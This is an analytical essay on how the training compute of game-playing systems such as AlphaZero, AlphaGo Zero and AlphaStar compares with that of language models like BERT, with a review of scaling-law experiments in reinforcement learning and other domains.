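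The number of FLOP per evaluation depends on the size of the network. AlphaZero's network has 40 main layers with about 590,000 parameters each, and it applies all of them at each point on the board. An evaluation therefore takes 2 × 40 × 590,000 × 361 FLOP, or 1.7 × 10¹⁰, on a Go board and 3.0 × 10⁹ on the 64 squares of a chessboard. For Go, learning from the games took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and generating them took 4.2 × 10²². For chess, learning took 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and generating the games took 9.8 × 10²¹.

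### Why the published figures are so low

Epoch AI lists AlphaZero's training compute as 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This falls between the compute used for learning in chess and in Go, and is far below the compute used to generate the self-play games for either. The same entry lists 5,064 chips, including the 5,000 that generated those games. If the FLOP figure included self-play, those 5,000 chips would have run at less than 1% of their peak speed.

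The match is closer for AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions and a network twice as deep as AlphaZero's. Updating the network took 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, exactly Epoch AI's figure. AlphaGo Zero also played 29 million games with 1,600 simulations per move. If its games were as long as AlphaZero's Go games, playing them took 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would explain why Rahman and colleagues put its training compute above 10²³ FLOP in 2024.

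Both figures are low because they leave out self-play, but that doesn't explain why AlphaGo Zero's is six times AlphaZero's. AlphaGo Zero learned from 2.2 times as many positions with a network twice as deep, which accounts for a factor of 4.4. AlphaZero's current figure and the old one for AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of about 1,000 or more, mostly because they count different things as training.

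The 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* let contributors calculate training compute from GPU-hours or from "backpropagation gradient updates", which suggests how self-play could be left out of an estimate. Counting hours on all the chips includes self-play, but counting updates doesn't. The two methods should roughly agree for a language model, since nearly all the chips' work goes into updates, but they differ by a factor of hundreds for AlphaZero.

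### AlphaStar: chips or boards?

AlphaStar's total has to come from the hardware. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained 12 agents for 44 days on 32 third-generation TPUs each. Google mounts these chips in fours on a board with a peak speed of about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If "32 TPUs" means 32 boards and utilisation was 33%, the total is

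12 agents × 32 boards × 3.8 × 10⁶ seconds × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP

If it means 32 chips, the total is a quarter of that, or 5.1 × 10²² FLOP.

The paper's description of its infrastructure suggests that the 32 units it reports per agent are boards rather than chips. For each agent, 16 devices with eight cores each ran the network during games, and a learner with 128 cores updated it. The total of 256 cores matches 32 boards, while 32 chips would have only 64. The Register (2019) also read the paper this way, counting 3,072 cores in all and estimating the price at about $3.2 million, based on Google's public cloud rates.

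Utilisation is harder to estimate. The learner used each recorded step twice, and each use took about as much compute as three evaluations. Producing the step took one evaluation for the agent and one for its opponent. The half of the hardware that played games therefore did at most about a third as much arithmetic as the half used for learning. If the learner ran at 33% utilisation, the players ran at about 11%, and the total falls to roughly 1.35 × 10²³ FLOP, not far above Epoch AI's figure of 1.1 × 10²³.

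Generating AlphaStar's training data took at most a third as much compute as learning from it, whereas for AlphaZero it took hundreds of times as much. This is because AlphaZero runs hundreds of simulations per move during training, while AlphaStar doesn't search before it acts. Games don't always require search. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go program called QZero by self-play without it. QZero reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's after five months on seven GPUs. If those GPUs did as much work as V100s at 30% utilisation, training took about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.5% of AlphaGo Zero's total including self-play. However, QZero is a good deal weaker than AlphaGo Zero.

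Game systems can learn from free human data too. Before any reinforcement learning, AlphaStar imitated players in 971,000 recorded games, and the resulting agents were already better than 84% of ranked human players. In a smaller experiment, agents that started without human data finished about 800 Elo points below agents that had only imitated people. AlphaStar would probably have needed much more training compute without those recordings. Human games mattered less in Go, where a self-taught AlphaGo Zero took less than 24 hours to overtake a version trained on them.

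These totals exclude the computers that ran StarCraft itself. For each agent, DeepMind used the equivalent of about 150 processors with 28 cores each to run the game. Running a board game takes very little compute by comparison, and training a language model on stored text requires no game.

### Sharing out the cost of pretraining

Language models have an accounting problem of their own, because BERT-Large's 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP paid for pretraining that served many tasks besides SQuAD.

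Fine-tuning for SQuAD cost very little. BERT-Large has about 340 million parameters, and SQuAD has about 87,000 training questions. Suppose that each question and its passage fill 384 tokens and that the model goes through the set three times, which was typical at the time. Then fine-tuning took

6 × 3.4 × 10⁸ × 87,000 × 384 × 3 ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

or about 1,400 times less than pretraining. A forecaster could charge SQuAD in any of three ways:

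| What SQuAD is charged for | FLOP |
|---|---|
| All of the pretraining, plus fine-tuning | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| One eleventh of the pretraining, plus fine-tuning | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Fine-tuning only | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ |

Epoch AI counts all of a model's pretraining toward its training compute and records fine-tuning in a separate column. This is the right figure for someone who has to build a SQuAD system from scratch using BERT's method, but it overstates the compute required for the task itself.

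Counting only fine-tuning compute is useful to a developer who already has the pretrained model. But it is a nearly meaningless measure of how hard reading is, because nearly all the learning happened during pretraining. A company that pretrained a better model could further reduce the fine-tuning compute needed for reading while using more compute in total.

Assigning SQuAD a share of BERT's training compute is a sensible compromise in principle, but somebody has to choose the number of tasks. The share above is one eleventh because BERT's developers reported results on eleven tasks. Others later used the model for far more, and with 1,000 tasks the compute assigned to SQuAD would fall to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The result would then depend on how popular the model became, which has nothing to do with reading.

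AlphaZero avoids this problem because DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. AlphaStar has a mild version of it. Only three of its 12 agents, one for each of the game's races, played people online. DeepMind trained the other nine to find weaknesses in the league of agents. Counting only the main agent for a single race would cut the training compute by a factor of 12, but that agent would have been weaker without the others to train against.

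### Search during play

Search during play counts as inference compute, and in Go it makes an enormous difference. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero with five seconds of search per move, and again with the network alone choosing its preferred move:

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master with search | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Lee Sedol, with search | 3,739 |
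| AlphaGo, the version that beat Fan Hui, with search | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |

The network alone is a little weaker than the program that beat Fan Hui, which puts it in the trained-expert band. Search adds 2,130 Elo points and raises it well above the world-champion band. If the Elo formula holds for a gap that large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, but nobody can check an Elo prediction so far from even odds.

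AlphaGo Zero's search takes little compute compared with its training. Judging by the speeds in the AlphaZero paper, searching for five seconds per move on four TPUs used roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per move. A game in which it makes 100 moves would take 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the program would have to play over a million games to use as much compute as its training did. BERT-Large uses about 2.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP to answer a SQuAD question, some 5,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero used on a move.

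Counting search therefore hardly changes the total, but the player's strength depends on it. After 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP of training, the player was superhuman with search and near professional level without it. A champion-level network that never searches would presumably need more training, and Andy Jones has measured how training compute trades off against search compute in a simpler board game.

### Labels from another program

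*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong chess player that neither searches nor plays against itself. The researchers had Stockfish, a leading chess program, score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the scores. It reached a rating of 2,895, grandmaster level, in fast online games against people, but only 2,299 against other programs.

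Training used 10 million batches of 4,096 examples with 79 tokens each, or about 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Stockfish produced 15.3 billion labels at 50 milliseconds each, which adds up to 8,864 days on one processor. A processor core does very roughly 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ operations per second, so labeling took between 8 × 10¹⁸ and 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Counting these operations raises the training total by less than 2%.

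That is surprisingly little compute, given that Stockfish supplied nearly all the chess knowledge. Stockfish runs quickly on ordinary processors because its developers have spent years refining it. It also has a small neural network, trained on the judgements of an earlier version of Stockfish. A full account would include that training and every earlier round, but much of the rest of what went into Stockfish is human labour, which can't be measured in FLOP.

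Later work at DeepMind used longer searches. For *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Stockfish spent at least one second on each of 3.1 billion chess positions, or about 98 years of computing time. The training data for Hex, another board game, came from 12 million games that an existing program had played against itself. The new model benefits from that self-play even if its training total leaves out the compute used for it.

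The choice of what to count can also reverse a ranking within chess. The searchless model took 200 times as much compute as AlphaZero's chess network if only updates count, but about half as much if self-play and labels count too. In the same tournament, the searchless model was 307 points stronger than AlphaZero's value network without search and 171 points weaker than AlphaZero with a short search.

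### Are self-play games experience or thinking?

People who leave self-play out of the count sometimes argue that the games are a kind of thinking. AlphaZero starts with the rules and receives no other information from outside, so everything it discovers follows from them. A person who works through variations at home is doing something similar, and nobody would say that she had played more games. On this view, the updates are the learning, and self-play produces material good enough to learn from. The compute used for learning could then look fairly similar across domains, while the compute used to produce the material varies.

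The other side argues that the games are experience in every way that matters. AlphaZero's network starts with random parameters and has no information about good play until games have been played to a result. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe such systems as trained "from their own experience". The number of games is also the same whether or not they are called imaginary, and a person playing one game a minute, without sleep, would need 84 years to play 44 million. Someone rehearsing chess in her head takes in little else, so the rehearsal uses up time she could have spent on other experience.

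It seems fair to call AlphaZero's games experience and its search thinking. A move that it plays leads to a real result under the rules, and the network learns from it. The 800 positions it searches before choosing that move are hypothetical, and most of them never occur in the game. By this division, nearly all the compute went to thinking.

But the search is also why the games are so useful for training. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang compares AlphaGo's search with the simplest reinforcement learning for language models. In that kind of training, a language model may write more than 100,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, not which tokens helped. Search gives AlphaGo a better move to imitate at every turn. Without search, AlphaZero would need another source of training targets, so the compute used for search belongs in the total. Language models that learn from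 their own attempts at a problem also use compute to generate their training data, so counting only the updates would understate their training compute.

The distinction still matters for claims about how much experience a system needs, such as comparisons with people, but not for forecasting how much hardware it takes to produce a trained system, because the chips have to do the computation either way.

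### The gap under each convention

The next table shows the compute of several game systems divided by BERT-Large's, for each of the three ways of counting pretraining toward SQuAD. A ratio above 1 means the game took more compute.

| Game system and what its total includes | FLOP | ÷ all pretraining | ÷ one eleventh | ÷ fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Atari (Epoch AI's figure) | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
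| AlphaZero, chess: updates only | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 1 | 130 |
| AlphaZero, chess: with self-play | 9.8 × 10²¹ | 35 | 380 | 48,000 |
| Searchless chess model: with or without labels | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 19 | 200 | 26,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero: updates only | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.3 | 25 | 3,200 |
| AlphaGo Zero: with self-play | 2.3 × 10²³ | 820 | 9,000 | 1.1 million |
| AlphaStar: 32 chips per agent | 5.1 × 10²² | 180 | 2,000 | 250,000 |
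| AlphaStar: 32 boards per agent | 2.0 × 10²³ | 720 | 7,900 | 1 million |

For AlphaGo Zero alone, the ratio of its training compute to BERT-Large's ranges from 2.3 to 1,100,000, depending on what is counted as training. Neither extreme is a fair comparison. The low ratio counts all of BERT-Large's compute but leaves out the compute used to generate AlphaGo Zero's training games. A reader who takes both figures from Epoch AI's current table will get this ratio without noticing the omission. The high ratio counts all of AlphaGo Zero's compute but almost none of BERT-Large's.

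The most consistent rule for a forecaster is to count all the arithmetic needed to turn an untrained network into the finished system, including self-play and all pretraining. This gives ratios of 35 for chess, 820 for Go and about 720 for StarCraft, or nearer 480 if AlphaStar's playing hardware ran at the lower utilisation. These ratios still compare systems at different levels of human skill, and two of the game systems also searched during play.

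DQN is the only system in the table from the average-adult band, and in that band no way of counting training makes the game take more compute than the language task. DQN took about 70 times less compute than fine-tuning BERT-Large, even when BERT's pretraining isn't counted. Generating its own play can't have added much uncounted compute either, because DQN runs its network once to choose an action and then learns from a batch of 32 stored ones. But the margin is small enough that an Atari agent trained with 100 times as much compute as DQN would use slightly more than the fine-tuning.

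## Do games and language scale differently in controlled experiments?

Well-known systems differ in budget, date and skill, however their compute is counted. Controlled experiments remove some of these differences. Researchers train networks of many sizes on one task with one method, record how fast each improves, and do the same for other tasks. They then fit each task's results with a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to model size, data and compute. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) is the most direct attempt to do this for games. The study was done at OpenAI, and one of its tasks was a simplified version of Dota 2, the game OpenAI Five played.

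### Measuring progress without a smooth score

Language models improve smoothly as training compute grows, at least when measured by cross-entropy loss, which training reduces. This loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Game scores can rise much less evenly. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, the player earns one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. An agent has to learn to aim and dodge before it averages 5 or 10 points, but it needs little extra skill to go from there to 15 or 20. The scoring rules therefore create bends in a graph of score against compute, and a formula that fits one part of the graph predicts the rest poorly.

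Hilton and colleagues got around this by using compute itself as the scale. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute needed to reach the same average score with a network of any size from the same family. Suppose averaging 15 points in StarPilot takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOP. Every agent that averages 15 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOP, even one that took 10¹⁶ FLOP to train because its network was badly sized. The measure can't predict scores higher than any the agents reached, and it can't compare skill at two tasks, because 10¹⁵ FLOP in StarPilot represents a different level of skill from 10¹⁵ FLOP in Dota 2.

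With intrinsic performance I on the left, the results roughly follow

I^(−β) = (Nc ÷ N)^a + (Ec ÷ E)^b

where N is the number of parameters, E is the number of environment interactions (steps in which the agent observes the game and acts), and the other symbols are positive constants that depend on the task. The left side falls as the agent improves. The term with N is the handicap from having a small network, and the term with E is the handicap from having too little experience. Unlimited play would shrink the experience term to nothing and leave the network's size as the only limit. Language models follow an equation of the same shape, with loss on the left.

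Compute is proportional to N × E, so on a fixed budget a larger network gets less practice. The best compromise for a budget C is

best N ∝ C^(1 ÷ (1 + a/b))

In StarPilot's hard mode, a is 0.453 and b is 0.533, so the exponent is 0.54. With 100 times the compute, the best network is 12 times as large and trains for about 8 times as many steps.

### The three test beds

Procgen is a collection of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. Hilton and colleagues used three of them (CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot) in easy and hard modes. The agents saw the screen and trained for 200 million steps. The largest network had about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest.

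The Dota 2 experiments used a one-on-one version of the game to save money, but training still lasted 13.6 billion to 82.6 billion steps. The agents received structured information about the game instead of pixels, and their networks had a memory of earlier steps.

In the last task, which isn't a game in the ordinary sense, the agent names handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. It gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The next digit is random, so the agent's answers don't affect what it sees. This set-up let the researchers vary the horizon length, the number of steps over which the learning algorithm credits an action with later rewards, from 1 to 256 without changing the task.

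### Similar exponents, very different coefficients

The exponent relating the best model size to training compute was between 0.40 and 0.65 in Procgen, 0.76 in Dota 2, and between 0.66 and 0.80 in digit labelling. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models and found an exponent of about 0.5 (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*), so model size and the number of training tokens should grow at the same rate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups have confirmed roughly equal growth, although the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the quality of the text. The ratio usually quoted is 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why an exponent near 0.5 keeps it almost constant as compute budgets grow.

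The exponents for games therefore lie on both sides of the one for language. The gap between 0.76 for Dota 2 and 0.5 for language is weak evidence that the two scale differently, because earlier researchers got 0.73 for language with a method closer to the one Hilton and colleagues used. The figure fell to 0.5 when Hoffmann and colleagues tuned each training run to its own length. Hilton and colleagues think careful measurement might give 0.5 in every domain, but call their own results inconclusive on this.

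The coefficients, the constants that shift each curve up or down, differ much more. The next table applies the researchers' fitted formulas to a network of 100,000 parameters. It gives the compute budget for which that size is best and the number of training steps that budget allows.

| Task | Exponent | Training compute (FLOP) | Environment interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit labelling, horizon 1 | 0.80 | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 11 million |
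| Digit labelling, horizon 256 | 0.66 | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 29 million |
| CoinRun, hard | 0.43 | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 22 million |
| StarPilot, hard | 0.54 | 6.7 × 10¹⁵ | 31 million |
| FruitBot, easy | 0.40 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 170 million |
| Dota 2, one against one | 0.76 | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | 69 billion |

Dota 2 takes about 2,000 times as much compute as digit labelling with a horizon of 1, the ratio that Hilton and colleagues highlight. The ratio is about 6,000 when measured in steps, because each digit-labelling step used three times as much arithmetic per parameter.

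Arithmetic per parameter distorts the Procgen rows far more. Those agents used convolutional networks, which apply the same parameters at many points of the image, so each parameter was used in about 2,100 FLOP per step, compared with 8 in Dota 2. For the same number of parameters, Dota 2 therefore takes 2,200 times as many steps as StarPilot but only 8 times as much compute. When designs differ this much, Hilton and colleagues suggest measuring size by the FLOP needed to run the network once. Their results for wider and deeper Procgen networks looked quite different when they counted parameters, but were much closer on that measure.

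Dota 2 and language are easier to compare, because a language model uses 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, close to the 8 per step in Dota 2. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) lists the older language fit, with the exponent of 0.73. By that formula, a language model of 100,000 parameters should get about 2.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP of training, and a Dota 2 model of the same size takes about 275 times as much. By the formula with the exponent of 0.5, the language model should get 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP, and the ratio is about 46,000. The smallest model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained had 70 million parameters, though, and at that size the ratio is about 190 with the exponent of 0.73 and 510 with the exponent of 0.5.

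These ratios compare models with the same number of parameters, not the same level of skill. The range of 190 to 275 is fairer because it comes from two similar methods, but it requires extrapolating the Dota 2 formula beyond 2 million parameters, the largest size at which Hilton and colleagues could check it.

### Why a long horizon raises the cost

Hilton and colleagues think that coefficients differ mainly because tasks have different horizons, and they used digit labelling to test the idea.

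When the horizon is 1, the algorithm credits each answer only with its own reward. With a longer horizon, it adds the rewards for later answers, giving less weight to more distant ones. This is necessary in most games, because a good move may not be rewarded until much later. In digit labelling, the later rewards depend on other digits, so including them only adds noise.

Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and the horizon is 99, which means that each later reward counts for 98% as much as the one before. The later rewards then add about 44 points to the credit for each answer, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The algorithm can learn to subtract the predictable 44 points but not the random variation. A right answer earns only one point more than a wrong one, so this noise is larger than the signal. With a horizon of 9, the standard deviation is only 0.4 points, and with a horizon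 of 1 there is no noise.

Each update to the network follows a gradient, an estimate of how changing every parameter would affect the reward. Noise in the credit becomes variance in the gradient. The variance from later rewards is proportional to h + 1/h − 2, where h is the horizon, and for long horizons this is nearly proportional to h. Some variance is there at any horizon, because the agent sees only a sample of digits and tries only some answers. Averaging over twice as many samples halves the variance, so an algorithm can offset the noise by collecting more samples in proportion. This gives

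samples needed ≈ fixed part + (constant × horizon length)

Suppose the fixed part is 10 million samples and each step of horizon adds 100,000. Training then takes 10.1 million samples at a horizon of 1 and 11 million at a horizon of 10, an increase of 9%. It takes 110 million at a horizon of 1,000 and about 1 billion at 10,000, which is nine times as many. A longer horizon adds relatively few samples until the noise from later rewards outgrows the fixed part. After that, the number of samples rises nearly in proportion to the horizon.

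The experimental results were broadly consistent with this. The number of steps agents needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with horizon length, though the linear fit was worse for large networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the number of steps fell as the horizon grew, which the researchers attributed to imperfect settings.

The measured effect was small, however. In the table above, raising the horizon from 1 to 256 multiplies the compute needed to train a network of 100,000 parameters by only 2.5. If compute kept rising linearly, the horizon would have to exceed 300,000 steps to account for the 2,000-fold gap between digit labelling and Dota 2. This crude extrapolation suggests that the horizon set in the algorithm explains only part of the gap. Hilton and colleagues mean something broader by horizon, including how long rewards lag behind the particular skills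 an agent is learning at the time, but they did not measure that in Dota 2.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) provides independent evidence that long horizons hold learning back. It studies offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded experience without acting. Many algorithms stopped improving well short of the best possible performance, even with datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, and methods that shortened the horizon helped substantially. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if an algorithm uses only short segments of play, good and bad strategies can become indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Tasks where this happens can't avoid the difficulty of a long horizon.

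### What digit labelling leaves out

Digit labelling has none of the features that make many games hard to learn. The agent doesn't have to explore, because every digit gives it a chance to earn a reward. Rewards arrive at every step, whereas a game may give no feedback for hundreds of moves. The steps are also independent, so a mistake never leads to a worse position. All three differences probably make the experiment understate the compute needed to learn a difficult game. Cotra's "effective horizon length", a quantity in her forecast of transformative AI, is meant to cover sparse and noisy rewards as well as delayed ones.

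Hilton and colleagues also have doubts about their fits. They took snapshots from long training runs instead of doing a separate run for each budget, which can distort the exponents. The exponents changed during training, and some of the larger networks didn't train long enough to benefit from their size. Reinforcement learning is also noisy, and the Dota 2 results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers advise against any conclusion that depends on the exact constants, but they trust the broader finding that coefficients vary by orders of magnitude.

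### A newer test of the same idea

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since dealt with several of these problems. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), they trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a harder game of exploration and fighting. They did separate runs for each budget, tuned the settings, repeated each run ten times, and measured network size by FLOP per frame.

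The exponents were 0.44 for StarPilot and 0.43 for Craftax, which fits the conjecture that careful measurement makes exponents more alike. The coefficients still differed greatly. In Craftax, the best network for a budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP uses about 2.7 × 10⁷ FLOP per frame. In StarPilot, the fitted formula implies that a network of that size is best for a budget of about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly 600 times less. Differences in arithmetic per parameter can't explain this gap, although the two games used different kinds of network.

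Zheng and colleagues also replaced the game score with a form of Elo rating. They gave two agents the same set of levels, counted a win for whichever scored higher on each level, and computed ratings from these wins. Ratings rose by 220 to 240 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A formula fitted to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP predicted the ratings at 10¹⁸ well, but its predictions at 10¹⁹ were about 80 points too high in both games. The raw scores were much harder to predict.

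One result in Craftax broke the pattern, with the larger of two networks doing better at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. This is probably because agents first learned to fight, then stopped fighting when they learned to enter the dungeon, which gave more reward. Replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from getting more practice for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law can hold for every reinforcement-learning task.

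### Is the difference due to games or to reinforcement learning?

Comparisons between game agents and language models usually change both the domain and the training method. Some experiments separate the two by training game agents to imitate recorded play, or by training language models on rewards.

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, trained networks to predict an expert's next action in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a complex dungeon game. This task is similar to predicting the next token of a text. Loss fell smoothly with compute in every game, and the agents' scores rose smoothly too. In NetHack, the best model size grew as compute raised to an exponent between 0.5 and 0.6, depending on the method and on whether the researchers used loss or score. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024) reports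 similar laws in a modern video game, but there the exponent depended on the network's design, so it is not a fixed property of a game. As compute increases, data should grow much faster than model size with one design, but more slowly than model size with another.

Language models trained on rewards behave less like ordinary language models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on reinforcement learning, mostly with maths problems whose answers a program can check. The share of problems that a model solved followed an S-shaped curve:

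R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, A is the ceiling on that share, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The ceiling depends on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A given method may therefore never reach human level, however much compute it uses. For example, if people solved 58% of the problems, the version with more precise arithmetic would match them given enough compute, but the other never would.

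Khatri and colleagues also let the model write longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. The model improved more slowly at first but had a higher performance ceiling. This resembles the effect of a long horizon because the reward comes only at the end, but longer answers also use more compute per attempt. The researchers left tasks with many rounds of interaction, which would be closer to games, for future work.

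These curves are reliable only when extrapolated a short way beyond the data used to fit them. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from the first half. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both the S-shaped curve and a simpler one, in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute, predicted maths results well up to twice the compute used for the fit. Predictions for coding and planning were less accurate. A comparison between games and language has to cover several orders of magnitude of compute, far more than a doubling.

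These experiments suggest that learning from rewards explains much of what is unusual about scaling in games. None of them trained the same network to the same skill both with and without rewards, so they can't show how large the effect is.

### Does language take more compute than images, or less?

Comparisons between domains other than games depend heavily on what the researchers hold fixed. Henighan and colleagues trained transformers to generate images, video and solutions to maths problems piece by piece, as a language model generates text. The exponent for the best model size was close to 0.7 in every domain, but the coefficients differed. Hilton and colleagues infer from this study that a model needs about 20 times as much training on small images (32 by 32 pixels) as on language. By the fitted formulas, this ratio grows with model size, from about 5 at a million parameters to 16 at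 a billion and 20 near 4 billion.

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) projected that language would need about 100 times more compute than images, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. They got ambitious accuracy targets for each domain from experts or earlier studies, then estimated the data and model size each target would require.

Error falls as a power of the amount of training data. For image classification the exponent is 0.309, so cutting the error from 19.4% to 5% takes (19.4 ÷ 5)^(1 ÷ 0.309), or about 80 times as much data. For predicting words the exponent is only 0.066, so cutting the loss from 3.37 to 2.48, a proportionally much smaller improvement, takes about 100 times as much data. The word model also needs far more parameters, 23.8 billion against 732 million for the image model. One pass through the data would take a single chip 84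 days for images, about 16,000 days for translation and 31,000 days for words, so a factor of 100 between images and language is a cautious estimate.

The two results are compatible because Henighan and colleagues compare models of the same size, while Hestness and colleagues compare models that reach a target, and their language target requires a model 33 times as large as their image target does. With those two model sizes, the formulas from Henighan and colleagues give 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for language and 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP for images. Language then takes about 8 times as much compute, even though an image model would take more than a language model of the same size. The tasks don't match exactly, since the image models in one study generate images and those in the other classify them, but the calculation shows how needing a larger model can make language take more compute than images.

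The choice of target matters just as much within a domain. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) collected results from 1,058 papers and estimated how compute rises as error falls. For answering questions on SQuAD, compute grew as the 7.7th power of performance, so halving the error takes about 200 times as much compute. For classifying images on ImageNet, the power was about 14, so halving the error takes about 16,000 times as much compute. The power was around 50 for translation, finding names in text and locating objects in photographs.

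Two of those last three tasks involve language and the third involves vision, so the differences within language are larger than the difference between SQuAD and ImageNet. This study drew on papers that used different methods in different years, so it was not a controlled experiment. Its projections also depend heavily on the choice of formula. For an error of 1% on SQuAD, Thompson and colleagues project 10²⁷ FLOP with one formula and 10⁴⁹ with another that fits the data about as well.

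### No experiment holds human level fixed

None of these experiments measures how much compute two domains need to reach the same human standard. Most compare networks of equal size or with equal budgets. Hestness and colleagues set a target accuracy for each domain, but the targets differ and lie beyond human level. The Elo ratings from Zheng and colleagues compare agents only with each other, because no person played in their league.

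To estimate the compute needed for human level from these results, a forecaster would also have to know how large a network each task requires. A difference in network size could easily outweigh the difference in coefficients. With the older language formula, a model 100 times as large takes about 550 times as much compute. If human-level reading needed a network 100 times as large as human-level Dota 2 does, reading would take more compute overall, even though Dota 2 takes 190 to 275 times as much for a network of a given size.

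Hilton and colleagues roughly compare how much experience, rather than compute, people and networks need. Someone playing a slowed-down StarPilot can average about 20 points after a few attempts. By the paper's formula, an infinitely large network would need 18 million steps to match that, or about 10,000 times as much experience. For Dota 2, they estimate the factor at 100 to 1,000. The person has an unfair advantage in both games, particularly StarPilot, because she already knows how to recognise objects on a screen.

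Tuyls and colleagues come closest to estimating the compute needed to reach human level. Besides their imitation experiments, they trained NetHack agents by reinforcement learning with budgets of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, then extrapolated the fitted curve to the average human score of 127,000 points. One fitting method gives a network with 4.4 billion parameters trained for 13.2 trillion steps, and the other gives 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion steps. At 8 FLOP per parameter per step, both come to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

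The NetHack forecast is roughly 1,700 times the compute BERT-Large used to pass the human baseline on SQuAD, and 19 times what DeBERTa used on SuperGLUE. It would make NetHack the first game in the average-adult band to need more compute than the language tasks. But the forecast is for almost 5 million times as much compute as the largest run it is based on, and the researchers couldn't afford to test it. In their imitation experiments on the same game, the fitted curve for scores levelled off well below the expert's score. If the forecast is right, average human play takes over 100 million times as much compute in NetHack as DQN used on its seven Atari games, a far larger gap than any between games and language in these experiments.

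## Why do some games need far more compute than others?

The compute gap between NetHack and Atari is so wide that games may not be a single domain in terms of compute. One way to find out why some games need more compute is to take one game and change only its size.

### Hex on seven boards

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this with Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, using a small, fast version of AlphaZero. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against each other. He set the top of the Elo scale, zero, at the level of MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on these boards. Random play on the 9 × 9 board is about 2,000 points lower.

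The pattern was the same on every board. Agents stayed at the level of random play until they had used some minimum amount of compute. After that, the best of them gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, until they reached perfect play. For the rising part, Jones's fit is

Elo ≈ 510 × log₁₀(training FLOP) − 430 × board size − 4,400

Each one-step increase in board size lowers performance by 430 points, and recovering them takes 10^(430 ÷ 510), or about 7, times as much compute. Going from size 5 to size 9 therefore multiplies the compute for perfect play by 7⁴, or about 2,400, from roughly 7 × 10¹² FLOP to 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Even the larger amount is modest, since Jones's fastest agent reached perfect play at size 9 in about three hours on one gaming graphics card.

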